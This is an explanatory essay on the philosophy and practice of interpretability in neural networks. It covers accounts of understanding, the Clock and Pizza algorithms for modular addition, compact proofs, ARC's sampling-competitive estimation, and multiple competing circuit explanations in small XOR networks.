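# What It Means to Understand a Neural Network

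## Four meanings of understanding a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are good enough, rather than choosing the weights themselves. Interpretability is the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers in the field often say that they understand a network, or part of one, but they do not all mean the same thing.

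Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the code for a network that can learn to recognise objects fits in fewer than 100 lines, and that students on a deep learning course can follow it. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Anyone who has them can read every one and compute every intermediate result, yet Lillicrap and Kording admitted that they could not say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, and that nobody they knew felt able to either. This leaves open whether understanding the network means understanding the code or the weights. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already pointed out that a researcher may know all of a network's connections, the rule that trained it and every training example, and still have to ask what understanding it would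 consist of.

Lillicrap and Kording chose the recipe, at least for now, because some skills seem hard to compress into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, where any handful of rules leaves out a lot about how to play better. Recognising objects is similar because it depends on many facts that can't be derived from simpler ones, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. Training stores these facts in the weights. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had not been compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions meant nothing to a human reader. The recipe is also more useful, because someone who knows the learning rule, the architecture and the training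 objective can build a variant for another task, while the weights alone are of little use outside the task they already perform.

The obvious objection is that nobody can tell from the training recipe what the trained network will do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as grown rather than built, because no human designed how the finished system should perform its task. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) recalls a 2017 experiment in which networks with the same architecture behaved differently depending on the data. They could fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, which is possible only by memorising them, and could also learn regularities from real labels that carried over to new examples. The data can be counted as part of the recipe, but then the only general way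 to find out what the recipe produces is to run the training, which brings us back to studying the weights.

Lillicrap and Kording left room for a description between the two, and they proposed a demanding test for it. A programmer should be able to use the description to write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, without training a network. They doubted that such a description exists for complicated tasks. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and their past states soon stop affecting them, but neither is true of brain cells.

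### Inside a network

A neuron, in this setting, is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with one more adjustable number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common such function replaces negative numbers with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of zero. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4, so the neuron outputs 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4, which is negative, so the neuron outputs 0. The neuron's output for a given input is its activation. Weights stay fixed after training, whereas activations depend on the input.

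Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous one as its inputs. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels enters the first layer as 784 numbers, and the last layer might output the probability that the picture shows a cat. During training, a program compares that output with the correct label, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all the changes, and repeats this with more examples.

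Language models are networks that predict text, and most of the large ones use a design called the transformer. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so a late layer can use what a much earlier one added. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

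A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as helpful answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grading procedure scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many recent models also write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought consists of tokens, like the rest of the model's output, and nothing in the design guarantees that it corresponds to the activations that produced it.

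Researchers also describe a network's internals in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. If a network has a feature for French text, its activations should point further in that feature's direction when the text is French. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns that the literature uses "feature" for both the internal direction and the property it represents, which philosophers distinguish as vehicle and content. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. Researchers usually test claims about features and circuits by deleting, replacing or adding something inside the network and seeing how the output changes, which is called an intervention.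 If a model handles French just as well after its supposed French feature is deleted, that is evidence against the claim about that feature.

### The four accounts, with a thermostat

Suppose a thermostat switches the furnace on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. What would it take to understand this thermostat?

One answer is that a person who understands the thermostat can say why it does what it does. The philosopher Carl Hempel gave this idea its classic form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes. He held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and particular circumstances, showing that it was to be expected. For example, the furnace came on at three in the morning because the room had dropped to 18.9 degrees and the thermostat acts below 19. But some deductions also work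 in the wrong direction. We can deduce that the room is below 19 degrees from the fact that the furnace has just come on, but the furnace does not explain the cold. Hempel's critics made this point with a flagpole, whose height explains the length of its shadow, though the shadow's length does not explain the flagpole's height. They also showed that a deduction can rely on irrelevant facts. All men who take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Many philosophers concluded that an explanation has to cite causes, not just provide a reliable basis for prediction.

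Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, argued that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it, not merely to have one, and that scientific understanding has no other source. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, treats grasp of a property as roughly the ability to recognise instances of it, so someone who recites "the contact closes" but could not tell a closed contact from an open one has not grasped much. Daniel Wilkenfeld, whose work Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on, connects understanding with compression. A minute-by-minute log of the furnace for one year has 525,600 entries, but given the room's temperature, the two numbers 19 and 21 are enough to reproduce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compression alone is not enough for understanding, since a zip file is compressed too and usually doesn't help anyone understand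 its contents. The test for this first account is to ask the person why-questions, including some about cases they have not yet seen, and check that the answers name causes.

An engineer might not be satisfied with this and want to open the casing. Inside an old-fashioned thermostat is a strip made of two metals. As the room cools, one metal shrinks more than the other, so the strip bends and closes an electrical contact, which lights the burner. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". The strip and the contact are entities, and bending and closing are activities. The organisation matters because a strip mounted the wrong way round would light the burner only when the room was already warm. A complete description covers every step from start to finish, so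 someone who can say that A leads to C but not what happens in between has described only part of the mechanism. We can test a description by checking that each part in the chain exists and behaves as described.

Philosophers disagree about how much lower-level detail the description needs. A famous model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but didn't specify the molecules that open and close them. Carl Craver, one of the three who proposed the definition, calls the model a mechanism sketch for that reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023). Other philosophers hold that leaving out detail can make an explanation better. The same question arises for neural networks. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) counts neurons, filters, circuits and features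 among a network's entities, but notes that single neurons are seldom good units for a human reader. Researchers have to find better parts and then show where in the network each part does its job.

Understanding something can mean knowing how to control it. Most people who own a thermostat have never opened it, but they know that turning the dial up would keep the furnace running longer and that painting the casing red would make no difference. James Woodward built a theory of causation on this kind of knowledge. In his theory, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, and a good explanation answers questions about what would have happened had things been different. Woodward offered this as a theory of explanation, so a separate account of understanding as control borrows only part of it, but many interpretability experiments rely on that part.

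Such knowledge has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a spring, whose force grows in proportion to its extension unless it is stretched too far. In Woodward's terms, the rule is invariant over a certain range of interventions. Similarly, setting the dial to 23 gives a room of about 23 degrees in October, but in a hard frost the furnace may run all day and never reach that temperature. The test of control is to predict what an intervention will do, carry it out, and keep going until the predictions fail.

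Durable understanding, the last of the four, is a label for a family of concerns and not an established school. It means knowledge of a network that stays true after retraining, fine-tuning, a change of model or better instruments. Suppose the householder replaces the old thermostat with a digital one. The new device has a sensor and a chip, and everything the engineer knew about bending metal is now false of it. The owner's knowledge of the dial still holds. The closest thing to a philosophical source is again invariance, this time under changes in background conditions: smoking causes lung cancer in people with different diets and in different environments. The borrowing is imperfect, though. On Woodward's view, an explanation of a neural circuit found in one kind of animal would be no deeper if many other kinds had the circuit as well. Wide application makes a finding more useful without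 making it a better explanation of the original case, so durability needs a test of its own. Researchers have to repeat the measurement on new inputs, on a fine-tuned copy and on the next model. (They can also study how a network's structure develops in training, the kind of work that Lillicrap and Kording recommended to neuroscientists.)

### Where the accounts overlap and come apart

The accounts overlap considerably. Someone who thinks the strip closes the contact would test this by holding the strip still and seeing whether the furnace stays off, which is an intervention in Woodward's sense. Craver's theory of mechanisms uses elements of Woodward's account. Williams and colleagues consider support for intervention a chief virtue of mechanistic explanations, because a person who knows which component is responsible for a behaviour knows where to change it.

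Still, it is easy to have one kind of understanding without another. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how it works. This gives us control without knowledge of the mechanism, and a householder who uses a thermostat's dial has the same kind of control. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* makes the related point that people can handle a thing, or predict what it will do, without being able to put that knowledge into words, as science requires. The digital thermostat shows that control can remain when the mechanism changes. For a neural network, we have a complete description at the lowest level, down to every multiplication, but nobody can take it in.

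Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think this last case has caused needless confusion. Their example is a network that assesses the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. It has 18 layers, was trained on 41,479 images, and in testing matched expert assessments 77% of the time over four categories of density. One can explain any of its classifications in Hempel's manner by deducing it from all the weights, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the most probable category wins. One can also give a mechanistic explanation, with nodes and layers as entities and signalling as an activity. Both explanations are enormously long, but in the view of Erasmus and colleagues they are still explanations, only harder to understand. Interpretation then means using an explanation to produce a more understandable one, for instance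 by restricting it to a single patient's image or by approximating the network with a simpler model.

Philosophers who think an explanation has to suit its audience would say that the list of weights explains nothing. Much of this disagreement is about the word "explanation", since both sides accept that the list would not help a doctor understand the network. Still, it is useful to distinguish an explanation from one that a person can grasp. By the standard of Erasmus and colleagues, Lillicrap and Kording already had the first for how their network told cats from dogs, but lacked the second.

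An explanation that people can grasp may still be wrong about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. An account of the bending strip could predict every click of the digital thermostat and still be wrong about everything inside it. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for mechanisms, seeks explanations with four properties. They concern the network itself rather than the larger software system around it, they refer to real entities, they trace a continuous causal chain, and evidence could refute them. Reading a model's chain of thought falls outside this definition because the text is part of the whole system's behaviour.

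The programme also rests on what they call explanatory optimism, the assumption that humans can understand most of what matters in how these networks work. They give no argument for it. If networks rely heavily on concepts that no human could learn, even a correct description of their mechanisms might not help readers understand them.

Williams and colleagues question the idea that every network has one true division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know, without asking which is the real level. On this view, a researcher trying to detect deception might reasonably divide a network differently from one trying to steer its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on the purpose and how much precision it requires, but they argue that a network also has a unique underlying explanation, given by its internal computations,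 against which to judge all the others. The disagreement matters most when two explanations of a network predict its outputs equally well and researchers need criteria for choosing between them.

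## A small network that does modular addition, explained almost completely

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 makes 1, and in general a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete accounts of a learned mechanism. The researchers trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, then worked out how it did so from its weights and activations.

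The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. An attention head moves information from one token position to another, in proportions that depend on the tokens. The transformer receives a, b and an equals sign, and outputs a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The answer with the highest score is the transformer's answer. Nanda and colleagues used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of a and b for training and the rest for testing.

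The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the test questions. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### The algorithm

The numbers from 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, so that each number corresponds to an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums wrap around at 113 because a full turn leads back to the start. The network does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113.

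The embedding, which is the table of weights that turns each token into a vector, supplies the coordinates of a and b on each circle. If α is the angle of a on one circle and β is the angle of b, these coordinates are cos α and sin α for a, and cos β and sin β for b. The attention heads and neurons then combine them into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

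sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Next, the output weights compare this point with the position of every candidate answer c, whose angle is γ:

cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

For each c, cos γ and sin γ are constants that the weights can store, so the comparison takes only multiplication by weights and addition. The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network then adds the results from its frequencies, so the score for c is a sum of terms of the form cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

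We can work through a small case by hand. Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, so that the right answer is 2. At frequency 1 the numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, which puts 3 at the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 at (0.62, −0.78). The first identity gives −0.90 × 0.62 − 0.43 × (−0.78) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.43 × 0.62 + (−0.90) × (−0.78) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is where 2 sits on the circle. Comparing it with each candidate gives the following scores:

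| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 added | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
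| Lead of the right answer | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.60 | 3.50 |

At frequency 1, the wrong answers that score closest to 2 are 1 and 3, because they are next to 2 on the circle. At frequency 2, the numbers are in a different order around the circle, and the closest wrong answers are 5 and 6. No wrong answer scores high at every frequency, so the correct answer's lead grows as we add more frequencies.

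With 113 numbers the circle is much more crowded, and a single frequency separates the right answer from its neighbours by only 0.0015. The network Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the gap between the right answer and the closest wrong one would be about 2.4.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure as an example of how differently a network may solve a problem that a person would do with simple carries.

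### The evidence

The first clue was that almost everything inside the network was periodic. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible weight, and later parts of the network used just five of those. The scores also had the predicted form. A formula with only five fitted coefficients accounted for 95% of the variance across about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

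The researchers also tested whether the network uses these quantities, since a good fit alone doesn't prove that it does. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When they blocked the ten directions through which the neurons were thought to affect the answer, one sine and one cosine per frequency, the loss rose from less than a millionth to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

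Some of the interventions improved the network. Deleting everything except the five frequencies from the scores cut the loss by 70%. This supports the account, because it means that what the account omits doesn't help with the task. But the network still computes the omitted part, and nobody has explained it or the 79 neurons that the simple formula fitted less well.

Knowing the mechanism also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured restricted loss and excluded loss on copies of the network saved during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions with those frequencies removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes through the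 data. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which showed that the circuit was forming even though accuracy on the test questions had barely changed. Test accuracy jumped in the last phase, up to about 14,000 passes, as the network shed its memorised solution.

The cause seems to be weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. The trigonometric circuit works with smaller weights than memorisation needs, and the networks didn't grok without weight decay or something similar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes later work that treated grokking as a competition between the two circuits. That theory correctly predicted that a network can "ungrok", losing its general solution when training continues on too little data.

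The method has a serious limit, though. A researcher has to know the finished circuit before choosing which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and they could explain it in detail only after it had happened.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve a practical goal. By that definition, we understand the modular addition network about as well as any network. We can explain why it answers 2 and not 3, name the parts responsible, and predict what happens when we delete one. The account also broadly held for other prime numbers and for networks with more layers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time.

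### The Clock and the Pizza

The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, and attention makes this multiplication easy. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, and another whose attention was fixed so that it could only add the two embeddings together. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles and learned the task perfectly, but they used different algorithms.

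The ordinary transformer used the method described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other averaged the vectors for a and b, which gives a point inside the circle. They call this method the Pizza, because the answer depends on which slice of the disc the point falls in. The point lies in the direction halfway between a and b, or exactly opposite. Its neurons then double the angle, which takes absolute values but no multiplication. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can compute an absolute value easily. The resulting score has an extra factor in front:

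|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

This factor makes the Pizza unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite each other, since their average is then close to the centre. In our example, 3 and 6 are 154 degrees apart at frequency 1, so the factor is only 0.22 and the lead of the right answer drops from 0.38 to 0.08. The factors at frequencies 2 and 3 are 0.90 and 0.62, so adding all three still gives the right answer a score of 1.75, against 0.22 for its nearest rivals. The trained network also needed more than one circle, answering 32.8% of questions correctly with one and 91.4% with three.

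Zhong and colleagues then compared the two formulas with the scores of the fixed-attention network, keeping one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variance and the Clock formula for about 75%. Someone who had thought only of the Clock could have mistaken that 75% for a sign that they were mostly right.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention between fixed and ordinary. As attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Some seemed to mix the two, and many used neither in a recognisable form. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% passed the test for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves,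 which they left for later study. So even for this task, the well-understood algorithms describe only some of the networks that solve it.

A more general description may cover both methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number below 15 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. The prime 59 has no such factors, but a neuron with frequency 15 peaks about every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers, so it roughly records the remainder after division by 4. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the right answer is the number that appears in every set. Whether the two networks share a mechanism depends on how much detail a mechanism has to include, a question that also arose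 with Craver's mechanism sketches.

Researchers have disagreed similarly about a wider class of tasks called group operations. A group is a set of things that can be combined in pairs, such as the ways of shuffling five cards, where doing one shuffle after another amounts to a third. Modular addition is a simple example. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks trained on such tasks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices, which extends the idea of sines and cosines to all groups. Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on shuffles of five and six items and concluded that they used cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues argued that both accounts had missed some of the structure, and proposed one that partly reconciled them. They used their account to prove something about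 the networks, as evidence that it was better.

### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

Suppose we want to prove that a network answers at least 90% of questions correctly. We could run it on every possible question, which gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding and soon becomes impossible as the inputs get longer. At the other extreme, we could state, without looking at the network, that its accuracy is at least 0%. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies proofs between these extremes. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of the checking and still prove a good lower bound.

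This measures an explanation in two ways. The length of the proof, in computing steps, shows how much work the explanation saves, and the tightness of the bound shows how much of the network's actual accuracy it captures. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case guarantee. A bad explanation produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one. A computer can check all 12,769 questions in addition modulo 113 in moments, so nobody needs the guarantee there, but the task is still useful for testing the method.

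Gross and colleagues tried it on one-layer transformers with attention but no neurons, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Proofs that used more understanding were shorter, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. Every approximation in an explanation leaves a small, patternless error. These errors mostly cancel out in the network, but a worst-case proof must cover the case where they all push towards the wrong answer, so the bound weakens with every step. The researchers also learned nothing substantially new from the proofs about how the networks worked.

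Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to the group-operation dispute. Using their explanation, they proved that 45% of the networks trained on shuffles of five items were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The earlier explanations on their own gave no useful guarantee. This is good evidence for the newer explanation, although more than half of the networks lack a guarantee that strong.

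The account of the Pizza fell short of the same standard. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip and colleagues, 2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had listed the neurons' output for every possible input to confirm that they double the angle. This showed what the neurons did but not how, so a proof based on it would save no work on that part of the network. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons perform a kind of numerical integration. Each contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a trigonometric curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral whose value contains the doubled angle.

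### Competing with random sampling

Gross and colleagues suggested that the problem of accumulating errors might go away if researchers replaced worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, centres its research on such estimates. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) proposed the standard that someone with the right explanation of a network should be able to estimate its average output at least as accurately as someone who uses the same amount of computation to run it on random inputs.

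They want this because some failures are too rare to find by testing. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so we would need around 10¹⁸ random tests to measure it. But if we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately with about a million tests and multiply the results.

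Running a network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an estimate of its average output, with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every type of network has an estimator that does about as well in about the same time, given the weights and a suitable explanation no longer than the weights. The explanation could simply state the answer, so Neyman and colleagues split the input into two parts and require good estimates of the average over one part for randomly chosen values of the other.

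The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not formally defined. The basic idea is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we start by presuming 50%, then check 1,000 numbers and find that 600 qualify. Sampling would put the share at 60%. A mechanistic estimate would correct the count for those 1,000 numbers and leave the rest at 50%, unless someone found a reason for the others to follow the same pattern.

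ARC's goal is very different from that of Nanda and colleagues. ARC expects its explanations to be written in a formal language. They might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so that only an algorithm could use them. On Strevens's view this wouldn't count as understanding, because nobody would grasp the explanation. An algorithm could still use it to estimate how often a model is likely to fail.

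The first full results came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied networks made only of layers of neurons, with random weights and with inputs drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The neuron from the first section, with weights of 2 and −1 and no bias, shows how one can estimate an average without running the network. If its inputs are independent and have a variance of 1, their weighted sum has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. A formula for the positive half of the bell curve then gives the neuron's average output as √(5/(2π)), or about 0.89. The paper's method calculates such summaries layer by layer, starting with means and variances and adding finer details of the distribution where they are needed for accuracy.

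They proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, sampling needs more computation than their best version by a factor equal to the network's width, up to a constant. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments used the ordinary kind that replaces negative numbers with zero. In networks 256 neurons wide, the squared error for a given amount of computation was around 1,000 times smaller than with sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when there were four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With the computation needed for about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of roughly one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%, where sampling would usually have found no such event.

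The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that these methods "break down as the depth grows". ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up the contest to improve on them. The first main phase used networks with 32 layers, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to give methods other than sampling a better chance.

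A bigger limitation is that ARC's guarantees cover networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything, and don't yet extend to trained networks. Training puts structure into the weights, and an explanation would have to describe that structure. Some experiments have used trained language models with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports that methods using these models' internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but worse than more sophisticated methods that only ran the models on chosen inputs. ARC hopes to record structure as training creates it and pass it on to the estimator, but according to its own researcher, it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this.

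## When several explanations fit the same network

Zhong and colleagues could tell the Clock from the Pizza because the two formulas predict different scores. It is harder to choose between explanations that agree on everything researchers have measured. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out its value. Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 10. They could be 4 and 6, or 1 and 9, and hearing the total again won't tell us which. We need a different kind of evidence, such as their difference. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence supports it and doesn't support any incompatible explanation.

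### Searching tiny networks exhaustively

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

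They searched the network in two ways. In the first, they found circuits and then interpreted them. They tested every possible part of the network on its own, and called it a perfect circuit if it still computed XOR without error. They found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, a simple operation such as AND or OR, so that the gates agreed with the activations throughout the circuit. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

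The other way was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for computing XOR from simpler gates and tried to match their intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Interpretations of the same circuit can conflict. Méloux and colleagues listed 24 interpretations of one circuit from another of their XOR networks. Two of its neurons, here called P and Q, react to the inputs in the same way. Their activation is high when both inputs are 0, medium when only one input is 1, and low when both are 1.

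| Inputs | P and Q | "Not both" | "Neither" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | high | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | middling | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | low | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XOR is 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. To read a neuron as a gate, we choose a threshold and count every activation above it as 1. With a threshold of −0.003, P computes "not both", because only its lowest activation falls below that. With a threshold of 0.321, P computes "neither". Q also computes "not both" with a threshold of 0.230 and "neither" with a threshold of 0.693. So in one interpretation P computes "not both" and Q computes "neither", and in another it is the other way around. Both interpretations fit every activation and give the right answer for every input.

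When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm.

Some of these numbers are less troubling than they seem. A circuit only has to do the task on its own, so a network with redundant parts will contain many circuits that qualify. A list of all of them could be a true description of the network. The conflict over P and Q is more serious because the same neuron has a different role in each interpretation.

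It's also unclear how far the result extends to large models. Networks that computed several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and language models perform far more than four tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

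### Causal abstraction

An intervention can distinguish between the two interpretations of P and Q. Suppose we run the network on the inputs 0 and 1, which puts both neurons at their middling level. We then replace Q's activation with the high activation it has on the inputs 0 and 0. If Q computes "neither", the output should change to 0. If Q computes "not both", nothing relevant has changed, so the output should stay at 1.

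Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. It is central to the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, to guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to how a network works. The theory compares a network N with a simpler algorithm A. A map assigns each intermediate variable X of A to a part V of N and translates the activations of V into values of X.

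To test the map, we need a base input b and a source input s. We run the algorithm on s and note the value of X, written X(s). Then we run it on b, but force X to take the value X(s). We do the same in the network, running it on b while forcing V to have the activations it had on s. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two outputs agree for every choice of b, s and X:

N(b; V ← V(s)) = A(b; X ← X(s))

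The same has to hold when we swap several variables at once and when we swap none, in which case it just means that the algorithm and the network give the same answers. (This is the version that researchers use in practice, where every swapped value comes from a real input. The general definition also allows other values.)

Perfect agreement is rare in real networks, so researchers measure how often the outputs agree. With n possible inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a variable X is

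IIA(X) = (1/n²) · Σ_b Σ_s 1[N(b; V ← V(s)) = A(b; X ← X(s))]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An XOR network has four inputs and therefore 16 pairs of base and source. When we swap Q, our two interpretations predict the same output for only 6 of the 16 pairs. If the network really behaved as the second interpretation says, the first would have an IIA of 6/16, or 0.375, even though it is right about every normal run.

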